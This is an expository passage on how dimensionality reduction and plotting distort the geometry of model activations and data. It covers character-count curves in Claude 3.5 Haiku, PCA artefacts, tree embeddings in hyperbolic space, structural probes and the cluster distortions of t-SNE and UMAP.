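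Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. Their vectors mostly stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

Weekday vectors from web pages scatter so widely that the points for different days overlap, but most of this scatter comes from the surrounding passages, which shift all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues found this by putting each of the seven days into the same passage and subtracting the average of the seven vectors. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. A PCA plot of weekdays in mixed text can therefore look like a filled ring even if no points lie between the days within any single passage.

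The staircase is less conclusive than these results. Part of it comes from the scores for the weekday names themselves. Researchers also do not fully understand why models respond weakly to changes in some regions of activation space. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept, and they did not test one that varies continuously, such as colour.

### Counting characters

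A character count with 150 values is much closer to a continuous curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains.

They wrapped prose at widths of up to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance of these averages. The averages form a curve like a spiral staircase in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

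A linear probe did not reveal this shape. It predicted the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but a linear probe can do as well on a gently bent curve, just as it could read latitude from a perfect globe. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that when representations are made of waves, a probe can add several waves to approximate a straight line, and each further wave reduces the error.

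#### Ripples

As the difference between two counts grows, their cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again, which produces faint stripes beside the diagonal in a table of all pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and call the accompanying bends in the curve "ripples".

They explain it with a toy model. The model starts with 150 vectors of length 1 in 150 dimensions, arranged in a circular order so that each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. It then keeps only the five strongest components: a constant, a pair of waves that complete one cycle around the circle, and a pair that complete two. The similarity between reduced vectors is a sum of these few waves, which can peak in one place but cannot stay at zero everywhere else. If the five components were equally strong, the cosine similarity would fall from 1 to −0.25 for vectors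 about 104° apart around the circle, then rise to 0.2 for opposite ones.

Ripples can arise without reducing the dimensions by PCA. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in the order and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same stripes. In three dimensions they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the loops that Modell and colleagues found for colours and dates.

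A bent curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while their vectors stay about equally long. On a straight line, 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish would need some very long vectors, and the rescaling inside a transformer would then remove most of the differences in length. The extra dimensions also allow an attention component to rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Their cosine similarity then rises from about 0.25 to nearly 1, which signals that the end of the line is close. Ringing causes some false matches, but attention weights grow exponentially with the strength of the match, so the strongest match dominates.

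#### Interventions in six dimensions

To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of about 50. The next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the strongest components harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens.

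The model therefore uses information in a six-dimensional space, while a flat plot shows only two dimensions. Because the researchers changed all six dimensions together, the experiment does not establish that each ripple matters. Fewer dimensions are enough when the range is smaller. For the number of characters left before the limit, which the model computes from the count and the line width, two components account for 92% of the variance, so a flat plot shows nearly all of it.

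### Do the ripples belong to the model or to PCA?

PCA finds smooth waves in many kinds of data, including data with no pattern worth explaining. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted its path. The walk's position follows half a cosine wave along the first component, a full wave along the second, and one and a half waves along the third. They proved that in a long walk, component *k* accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Plotted together, these two components form a smooth U, as if the walk had turned around halfway and come back.

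In so many dimensions, each random step is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the points, so every such walk produces the same U without ever turning around.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were interested in plots of a network's parameters during training, which often look similar. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow how transformers change during training, and warns that a turning point in such a plot may not mean anything. Its interpretation of one turning point relies on separate evidence from the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs. Plots that show a chain of reasoning as a path through activation space also need to be checked against separate evidence.

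Neuroscientists have run into this problem in recordings of brain cells. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every cell produces the same brief pulse of activity, but at slightly different times. If the pulses coincided, one component would describe them all. A small shift adds a small multiple of the pulse's rate of change, so a second component appears, with one peak and one trough, even though the cells all share one pattern. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a study by Shinn of these phantom oscillations, which appear whenever signals are smooth or shifted. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components.

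In all these cases, the similarity of two points depends mainly on how far apart they are in some order. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives waves from the same kind of symmetry in physics, and the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word co-occurrence have the same origin. In their data on months and years, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which makes the slowest waves the strongest. A third component therefore adds a ripple from a faster wave to the circle of months. According to their formula, when a loop has many evenly spaced values, the circle accounts for at most about 61% of the variance and faster waves account for the rest.

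A random walk also produces an exponential decline if something keeps pulling it back towards a centre, a case that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse. An ideal set of year vectors and an ideal walk of this kind would have the same distances between all their points, so neither PCA nor any other method that uses only distances could distinguish them.

The ripples are in the activations, and PCA only determines which of them a plot shows. PCA rotates the data and drops some coordinates, so it cannot bend a straight line. The ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku also appears in the directions of its sparse features, which Gurnee and colleagues did not obtain by PCA. Bends of this kind appear wherever similarity fades smoothly along an ordered concept, so they need no special explanation, such as a historical event at the point where the curve of years turns.

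The order is not an artefact either, because the sequence of the months is not an input to PCA. To test how firmly the statistics of language fix this order, Karkada and colleagues also removed every count of two months occurring together in Wikipedia and trained word vectors on the remaining statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and how often a month occurs with them is enough to place it in the year.

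This explanation does not directly apply to character counts. No word names a token's position in its line, so the model has to compute the count. The ripples in the character-count curve more likely come from the need to fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. Both causes produce ripples, so the shape of a curve is not enough to tell which one produced it.

### Which relation to keep

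A plot meant to show whether a model has the years in order, or how it spaces them, should preserve order and length along the curve. The simplest such plot puts the year on one axis and the distance along the curve on the other. Even spacing then gives a straight line, and the growing gaps between recent years in GPT-2 give a line that steepens. This plot preserves order and length however many dimensions the curve bends through, but it depends on a good estimate of the length. Joining too few points with straight lines gives an underestimate. With seven equally spaced points on the four-dimensional curve, the estimate is only 76% of the true length.

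A closed loop can be drawn as a circle with the right lengths around the edge, but the straight-line distance between opposite points is then too short by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57, relative to the distance between near neighbours. This happens because the loop closes, and a higher-dimensional plot would not help.

Straight-line distance and cosine similarity matter more for judging which values a model treats as alike, since attention compares vectors by their dot products. A grid with one coloured cell for each pair of values shows every cosine similarity exactly and makes ringing easy to see. Several PCA plots side by side can show the curve itself. The squared distances in plots of components 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 add up to the squared distance in all six dimensions, so three flat plots of the character counts would leave out only 5% of the variance.

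The two relations can also give opposite results, as they do for the points 60° and 120° apart on the four-dimensional curve. A plot that joins its points with a smooth line encourages readers to rely on length along that line, which is reasonable for 150 character counts or 100 years. For weekdays, the evidence so far supports only seven separate points, so it is better to draw the points without a line.

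## Trees: drawing on a curved surface instead of a plane

A parsed sentence is a tree, and so is a hierarchy of concepts such as animal, mammal and dog. A tree consists of nodes joined by edges, with exactly one route between any two nodes, and the tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on that route. The smallest tree that branches has a centre and three leaves. Each leaf is at distance 1 from the centre and 2 from every other leaf, because the route between two leaves passes through the centre.

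A symmetrical flat drawing puts the leaves at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the centre in the middle. If the edges have length 1, the leaves are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15. Adding dimensions doesn't reduce it. If u, v and w are the vectors from the centre to the leaves, then |u − v|² + |v − w|² + |w − u|² = 3(|u|² + |v|² + |w|²) − |u + v + w|². The average squared distance between leaves is therefore at most three times the average squared edge length, in flat space of any dimension.

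No smooth surface fits the four points exactly either, as Liu, Li and Li (2026) explain in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*. The route from one leaf through the centre to another would have to be a shortest path, and a shortest path on a smooth surface has no corners. So any two edges would have to leave the centre in opposite directions, which is impossible for three edges.

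Curvature affects the size of the error. On the globe, the three equator points were only 1.33 times as far from one another as from the pole. That ratio is further from 2 than the flat drawing's 1.73. A surface of negative curvature comes closer to 2 than either.

### Running out of room

A flat drawing of a tree becomes much more distorted as the tree grows. In a complete binary tree, every node above the last level has two children, so *h* levels of branching produce 2^*h* leaves. These leaves are all within *h* steps of the root, but the area of a disc of radius *h* is only π*h*². The longest distance between leaves is *h* times the shortest, so by the bound for crowded points in the section on evenly spaced points, a flat drawing has a distortion of at least (2^(*h*/2) − 1)/*h*. This lower bound is 3.1 for 10 levels and 51 for 20.

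Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003) proved in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* that any tree with *n* nodes and edges of equal length can be drawn in the plane with distortion at most a constant times √*n*. They put the root at the tip of a wedge, divide the wedge among the branches in proportion to their numbers of nodes, and repeat this at every node. They then shift nodes up by different amounts to separate those still too close together. No method can improve on √*n* by more than a constant factor for all trees, because a tree with one centre and *n* − 1 leaves needs distortion of that order.

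Flat space with unlimited dimensions distorts trees far less than a plane does, but some distortion remains. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) restates Bourgain's theorem that the smallest possible distortion for a binary tree of depth *k* is proportional to √(log *k*). Doubling the distortion requires raising the depth from *k* to *k*⁴. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) gives the same bound as √(log log *n*) for a tree with *n* nodes. Most of the error in a flat drawing of a large tree therefore comes from having only two dimensions.

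### Giving each edge its own axis

With enough dimensions, squared distances can represent a tree exactly. The root is at the origin, and each edge has a direction perpendicular to all the others. Each node is 1 unit from its parent, in the direction of the edge that joins them. The route between two nodes *m* edges apart then consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is *m*. For the centre with three leaves, the leaves are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the squared distance between any two is 2.

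In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) used this construction to explain a discovery by Hewitt and Manning about BERT, an early language model from Google. Hewitt and Manning had fitted a single linear map, called a structural probe, to BERT's activation vectors for many sentences. The squared distance between two words' mapped vectors roughly matched the words' distance in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Hewitt and Manning had asked why the match required squaring.

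One reason to square the distances is that no smaller power works for every tree, since any power below 2 fails for a centre with enough leaves. The construction is also easy to approximate with random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. If every node is one random step from its parent, squared distances match the tree distances on average. In 1,024 dimensions, as in the larger version of BERT, they are typically within about 4%.

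Ordinary distances are still wrong, because nodes 16 edges apart are only four times as far apart as neighbours. A reader would have to square every distance to recover the number of edges. A tree with *n* nodes also needs *n* − 1 dimensions, and a plot has only two. In an ideal version of the binary tree with 10 levels, the first two principal components account for only about 18% of the variance. The first component separates the two halves of the tree, and the second shows part of the next split. A long chain without branches would fit on a straight line, but PCA draws it as a U when its steps are perpendicular, because it then has the same distances as the random walk in the previous section.

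Coenen and colleagues added the lost information to the plot. They drew the words of a sentence with PCA, joined grammatically linked words with lines, and coloured each line by how far its length in the full space was from the ideal. Dotted lines marked unlinked words that were much closer together than they should have been. The average squared distance between linked words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of grammatical link.

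#### What later work found

Structural probes do worst on links between distant words and on deeply nested links, where a tree matters most. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on BERT, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered the share of correct links by about 40 percentage points. Overall, the probes were much better than distances between the unprocessed activation vectors, but they were no better for the most deeply nested links, ten levels down. The predictability of the words made little difference.

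Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the tree. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. How well a probe recovered a model's trees did not predict how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In some of the hardest tests, they checked whether the probe found the specific link that the grammar depended on. The probe's finding the link and the model's choosing the right sentence either both happened or both failed to happen only 40–60% of the time.

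Hierarchies of concepts may have a similar geometry. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes a proposal by Kiho Park and colleagues that models represent hierarchy through perpendicular directions. For example, the step from "animal" to "mammal" would be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical arrangement is real, but that it can arise from how often words appear near each other and does not require exactly perpendicular directions. Whether the directions are exactly perpendicular matters less for a plot, because a large hierarchy has too many branches to fit on a page either way.

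### More room in the hyperbolic plane

The hyperbolic plane is a surface with Gaussian curvature −1 everywhere. A circle of radius ρ on it has a circumference of 2π sinh ρ, which grows exponentially. At radius 10 the circumference is about 69,000, compared with 63 on a flat page. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) gives this growth as a reason to use hyperbolic space for hierarchies, because the number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially too.

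The centre with three leaves shows how the fit improves. The leaves are again in directions 120° apart.

| Surface | Length of each edge | Distance between leaves, divided by edge length |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | 1.57 | 1.33 |
| Plane | any | 1.73 |
| Hyperbolic plane | 0.1 | 1.73 |
| Hyperbolic plane | 1 | 1.79 |
| Hyperbolic plane | 5 | 1.94 |
| Hyperbolic plane | 10 | 1.97 |
| The tree itself | any | 2 |

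Very short edges behave as they do on a flat page, because any smooth surface is nearly flat close up. With long edges, the shortest path from one leaf to another runs in almost to the centre and back out. This path is at most ln(4/3), or about 0.29, shorter than the route through the centre, however long the edges are. Lengthening the edges therefore makes the relative error as small as one likes, whereas on a flat page it enlarges the drawing and leaves the relative error unchanged.

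Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, extended this to whole trees. He puts the root anywhere and spreads its children around it at a chosen distance. Each child's own children go at the same distance from it, in directions well separated from one another and from the parent. The branches don't run into each other because the space available grows exponentially with distance. The hyperbolic distance between two nodes is shorter than the path along the tree by at most a fixed amount for each node in between. This amount depends on the angles but not on the edge length, so long enough edges bring the distortion below 1 + ε for any ε above 0. With edges of length 10, the distortion is about 1.03 for a binary tree of any depth.

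Sarkar's construction also lets us recover the tree's links from the points alone, by joining all the points with the shortest possible total length of line and adding no new points. On a flat page, no placement of the points allows this if any node has more than six neighbours, but Sarkar cites a proof that one always exists if no node has more than five.

In practice, the construction requires high numerical precision. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, applied a version of it to WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They scored how well each concept's nearest points matched its neighbours in the hierarchy, with 1 as a perfect score. Two hyperbolic dimensions gave 0.989, whereas an earlier method had reached 0.87 with 200. But with two dimensions, each coordinate needed almost 500 bits, while computers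 normally use 32 or 64. With ten dimensions, each coordinate needed only 32.

#### Are activations hyperbolic?

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances between a prompt's tokens are. The test takes four points and, for each of the three ways to split them into two pairs, adds the distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. By this measure, activations were least tree-like in a model's middle layers and usually became more tree-like in the final layers.

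However, points without a hierarchy can also score well. If all the points are the same distance apart, all three sums are equal and the score is perfect, but the matching tree is a centre with one edge to each point, which has no levels. Activation vectors can be close to equidistant, so their score needs to be compared with the score of points that have no hierarchy.

A model trained to use hyperbolic space may make little use of its curvature. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examined models that represent images and captions in hyperbolic space. The trained models stayed so close to flat geometry that the local distortion was at most 2.2%. Their representations therefore gained little from the extra room, as with a tree whose edges are very short.

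### Back onto a flat page

A reader still has to view the hyperbolic plane on a flat page or screen. Its curvature is −1 and the page's is 0, so by Gauss's theorem a flat map of any region of the hyperbolic plane must distort some distances.

The usual map is the Poincaré disc, which squeezes the whole hyperbolic plane into a disc of radius 1. Like the Mercator map, it keeps angles and gives up distances. For two points *x* and *y* in the disc, with |*x*| the distance from *x* to the centre on the page, the hyperbolic distance is

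*d*(*x*, *y*) = arcosh(1 + 2|*x* − *y*|² / ((1 − |*x*|²)(1 − |*y*|²)))

The denominator approaches zero near the rim, so a tiny gap there can represent a large distance. On a disc with a radius of 10 cm, four consecutive steps of length 2 straight out from the centre are drawn 7.6 cm, 2.0 cm, 3.1 mm and 0.4 mm long. Most of a tree's nodes are in its last few levels, so most nodes end up in a thin band at the rim.

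Using the hyperbolic plane cannot reduce the distortion of the final picture, because that picture is still a flat drawing of the same nodes. A binary tree with 10 levels has a distortion of at least 3.1 either way. A third dimension solves the problem for a sphere but not for the hyperbolic plane. *Trees and Markov convexity* notes that Bourgain's theorem also rules out any map of the whole hyperbolic plane into flat space with bounded distortion, even if that space has infinitely many dimensions.

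The disc gives a clear view of one part of the tree at a time. A hyperbolic plane looks the same from every point, so software can move any node to the centre without changing any hyperbolic distance, much as one turns a globe. The area around that node then appears large, and the rest shrinks towards the rim. An ordinary tree diagram is often enough for a small tree. Height on the page can show each node's depth exactly, and the reader can find any tree distance by counting edges.

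### Choosing a surface to match the data

Bergsson and Hauberg (2022), in *Visualizing Riemannian data with Rie-SNE*, cite Gauss's theorem as a reason to plot curved data on a curved surface. Their method, for data on a known manifold, builds on SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE. SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the plot to give similar probabilities. Rie-SNE bases these probabilities on a random walk along the manifold, so they depend on intrinsic distance. The plot can be on a plane, a sphere or another surface.

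One test of Rie-SNE used images of handwritten digits from 0 to 5. Rescaling each image's list of 576 pixel values to length 1 put the images on a 575-dimensional sphere. Rie-SNE grouped the digits well on both a plane and an ordinary sphere, while a method based on PCA left them mixed together on a plane and less clearly separated in three dimensions. A second test used the changing relationships between the prices of ten cryptocurrencies, and Rie-SNE recovered the order in time on both surfaces.

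Since the plane worked too, these tests are not evidence that the spherical plot was necessary. Matching the curvature also doesn't solve the larger problem of lost dimensions, because 576 points can be equally far apart on the 575-dimensional sphere, but at most four can be on an ordinary sphere. Gauss's theorem is the main obstacle only when the data's manifold is two-dimensional. The night sky is such a case if the model's representation of it is a thin sphere.

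UMAP can also place data on other surfaces. Its documentation page *Embedding to non-Euclidean spaces* places one set of handwritten digits on a plane, a sphere, a torus (the surface of a doughnut) and the hyperbolic plane. It then redraws the sphere as a map of latitude and longitude, and the hyperbolic plane as a Poincaré disc. UMAP will put the same digits on any of these surfaces, so a plausible picture on a sphere is not evidence that the data are spherical.

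UMAP's torus has zero Gaussian curvature, like the surface made by the weekday and month circles earlier, so it can be cut open and laid flat without stretching. The doughnut in the documentation is less accurate than this flat layout because its outer rim is twice as long as its inner rim, while the two have equal length on UMAP's torus.

### Any set of distances fits some smooth surface

Every dataset can be drawn on a curved surface with almost no distortion if the surface can be as complicated as necessary. Liu, Li and Li proved that for any finite set of points, with any consistent distances between them, there is a smooth closed surface in three-dimensional space that nearly preserves those distances. No distance along the surface is shorter than the given one, and none is more than 1 + ε times as long, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

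The construction uses thin tubes:

1. Place the points along a twisted curve in space, chosen so that no four of them lie in one plane. Straight lines between the points then never cross.
2. Join every pair of points with a straight line, and shrink the whole drawing until each line is shorter than the distance it has to represent.
3. Add fine waves to each line until its length is very slightly more than that distance.
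4. Thicken every line into a narrow tube, joined smoothly to the others at the points, and keep only the outer surface.

A path along the surface has to follow the tubes, so it is about as long as the route along the lines. A tree needs tubes only for its edges, so the surface is a stretched, branching version of a sphere. The centre with three leaves becomes three thin tubes that meet in a smooth junction. This surface can fit the tree with an arbitrarily small error, but it cannot fit it exactly.

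Every independent loop of tubes adds a handle, like the hole in a doughnut. A surface joining *n* points with a tube between every pair has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 handles, which is 3 for four points and about 50 million for 10,000.

Such a surface is of little use as a picture. The points' positions in space are arbitrary, and the distances are encoded in the waves of the tubes, so a viewer would have to measure along a tube to learn how far apart two points are. A table of distances gives the same information more conveniently. Drawing the surface on a page would also hide most of the tubes behind others.

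The theorem has a more important consequence for the manifold hypothesis, the claim that high-dimensional data lie near a smooth manifold of low dimension. For every finite table of distances, there is a smooth two-dimensional surface that reproduces them, up to an error too small to measure. So without further conditions, distances between finitely many activation vectors can't be evidence against the claim that they are distances along a two-dimensional manifold.

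The hypothesis is testable only if it limits how complicated the manifold can be. Liu and colleagues cite Fefferman and colleagues, who test whether data lie near a manifold that has limited volume, does not bend too sharply, and does not come too close to itself. The thin, wavy tubes would fail this test if the limits were strict enough. A researcher who reports that activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold should therefore also report how tightly it bends and how densely the data cover it.

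## Clusters: what t-SNE and UMAP keep and what they invent

t-SNE rearranges points even when they already lie in a plane and need no projection. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping round clouds in a plane and ran t-SNE on them. It produced two well-separated clusters and pushed the points from the overlap to the clusters' edges. At another setting, it broke the clouds into many small pieces. These changes come from the quantity that t-SNE minimises. Curvature and a lack of dimensions can't explain them, because the data were already flat and two-dimensional.

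### How t-SNE places the points

Like its predecessor SNE, t-SNE arranges points on the page to reproduce the affinities in the data, which measure how strongly two points count as neighbours.

For each point *i*, t-SNE centres a bell curve of width σᵢ on the point and gives every other point *j* a share that falls with its distance *d*ᵢⱼ:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

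The sum runs over all points *k* other than *i*, so the shares add up to 1.

The user controls the widths through a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. If *k* points had equal shares and the rest had none, the perplexity would be exactly *k*. In general it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the shares, in bits. The software adjusts each σᵢ until point *i* has the chosen perplexity, often 30. A point in a sparse region therefore gets a wide bell curve and a point in a crowded region a narrow one. The affinity of a pair is the average of the two shares divided by the number of points *n*:

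*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j* | *i*) + *p*(*i* | *j*)) / 2*n*

On the page, t-SNE replaces the bell curve with a curve that falls more slowly, from Student's t-distribution. If *e*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the page, their affinity there is

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *e*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *e*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs. Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two sets of affinities:

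Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large *p* and a small *q* adds a lot to this sum, so t-SNE penalises drawing close neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. Each step of the optimisation pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart. During an opening phase called early exaggeration, the software multiplies the pull between neighbours by a constant, usually 12.

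UMAP also adjusts a scale for each point, but it starts from a graph that links each point only to its nearest neighbours. A link's strength depends on how much farther away that neighbour is than the point's nearest neighbour. UMAP then uses cross-entropy to compare each link's strength in the data with its strength on the page, without dividing the strengths by a sum over all pairs.

### Well-separated clusters come out separated

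Two theorems support the use of t-SNE for finding clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration and proved that points from the same well-separated cluster draw together exponentially fast, but gave only an informal argument that different clusters stay apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that different clusters stay apart. Their theorem requires all distances within a cluster to be nearly equal and distances between clusters to be sufficiently larger. Many standard statistical models of clusters meet this condition, including well-separated bell-shaped clouds in many dimensions.

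The theorems do not quite describe t-SNE as people use it. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that both theorems let the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to the number of points instead of fixing it at 12. Arora and colleagues' theorem also describes the plot at the end of early exaggeration, and in Li and Mossel's experiments the plot changed a good deal after that. For UMAP, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) say in *EmbedOR* that they know of no significant theorem.

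The theorems also don't cover cases where the condition fails. Yang and colleagues, cited in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), found real datasets with distinct clusters that t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning. A plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

### The same plot from barely separated clusters

A reader of a plot needs to know the converse, whether clear clusters in the plot mean clear clusters in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that one cannot infer the strength of the data's clusters from the plot, measuring strength with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and the silhouette score is the average over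 all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 for points that are all equally far apart.

Suppose two clusters of 20 points are arranged so that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004.

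t-SNE cannot distinguish these two datasets. Adding 1,000 multiplies the top of the formula for *p*(*j* | *i*) by exp(−1000/2σᵢ²), and it multiplies every term of the sum at the bottom by the same factor, which cancels. The shares don't change, so the perplexity, the widths and the final affinities don't change either. The same holds for any dataset and any constant.

We can construct points with the larger squared distances by moving each original point √500 (about 22.4) along its own new axis, perpendicular to all other axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, this adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to the squared distance between any two points.

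At a perplexity of 30, the best possible plot for this example puts all the points of each cluster on one spot, with the two spots 2.08 apart. In the data, 4.4% of each point's affinity goes to each of the 19 others in its cluster and 0.83% to each of the 20 points in the other cluster. The affinities in the plot match these exactly, so the relative entropy is zero. The plot has a silhouette score of 1, whether the data's score was 0.67 or 0.004.

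The gap of 2.08 contains no information about the distance between the clusters. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the plot unchanged, because the widths grow in proportion. Scaling the squared distances and adding a constant to them can turn 1 and 9 into 1 and 100, or 1 and 1.01, without changing the plot. The gap does depend on the perplexity. For the same 40 points, it is 3.4 at a perplexity of 25 and 1.3 at 35.

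#### A weakness that is also useful

Bergam and colleagues tested the effect on real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and built an "impostor" dataset with the resulting distances. Its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original, although the clusters in the impostor data were much weaker. When researchers first reduce the data with PCA, as many do, the cancellation is no longer exact, but datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots in the paper's tests.

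UMAP's plots of the two cell datasets also looked alike, except that the clusters changed places. They probably looked alike because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each distance, so a constant added to every distance would cancel. A large constant added to the squared distances nearly cancels too.

The clusters in the impostor dataset are real but faint. Adding a constant to every squared distance keeps the distances in the same order, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. Random noise in many dimensions has almost the same effect, because it increases every squared distance by nearly the same amount. t-SNE ignores this increase, so it can find groups that noise has almost hidden. Bergam and colleagues ran it on two bell-shaped clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the plot hardly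 changed.

The positive theorems cover such cases too. For clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the theorem by Arora and colleagues requires the centres to be only about *d*^(1/4) apart in *d* dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that is a separation of 8. Two points from the same cloud are then typically 90.5 apart and two from different clouds 90.9, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.004. t-SNE correctly shows two groups, but a reader who sees a wide gap between them will probably think they differ far more than they do.

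### Different plots from nearly identical data

Adding a large enough constant to every squared distance between points and then rescaling brings any dataset as close as one likes to a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal. The t-SNE plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues conclude that every plot t-SNE can produce from *n* points is also a plot of some dataset that is almost a regular simplex. Two datasets can therefore have nearly identical distances and completely different plots.

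They showed this with 200 equidistant points. Changing the squared distances by 1% or less produced very different plots, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. They designed these changes deliberately, and chance would rarely produce such orderly patterns. But squared distances among random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically vary by about 1.6%, so the differences that shape a plot of nearly perpendicular feature directions may be no larger than those that arise by chance.

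Running the method several times is only a partial check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) overlays many runs from different starting conditions, so that unstable points and clusters stand out. But it also reports datasets on which the plots were extremely stable while fitting noise.

#### Collapse to a point

For exactly equidistant points, the best t-SNE plot is a single dot. All the affinities in the data are equal, so a perfect match needs equal distances on the page, and more than three points can be equally far apart on a page only if they all coincide. Li and Mossel proved that for random points on a sphere, the best plot puts nearly all of them in a disc whose radius shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

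Their theorem assumes that every point has the same fixed width σ. In practice, the software sets the widths to reach a given perplexity, and when distances are nearly equal it makes the widths small enough for tiny differences to matter, which counteracts the collapse. Li and Mossel ran ordinary t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, on 1,000 points from spheres in up to 100,000 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the points shrank together during early exaggeration and spread out again afterwards. In 100,000 dimensions, the final picture was smaller too. Plotting software normally enlarges a picture to fill the page, so a reader would notice only if the axes had numbers.

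The theorem also concerns the best possible plot, which t-SNE may never reach. To see how the result fits with the positive theorems, Li and Mossel removed a wide band around the equator of the 20-dimensional sphere, leaving two caps. t-SNE separated the caps correctly but showed almost none of the structure inside them. So the arrangement of points within a cluster can be nearly meaningless even when the cluster is real.

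### One added point, and outliers that disappear

Adding a single point can erase real clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The same happened with 5,000 points.

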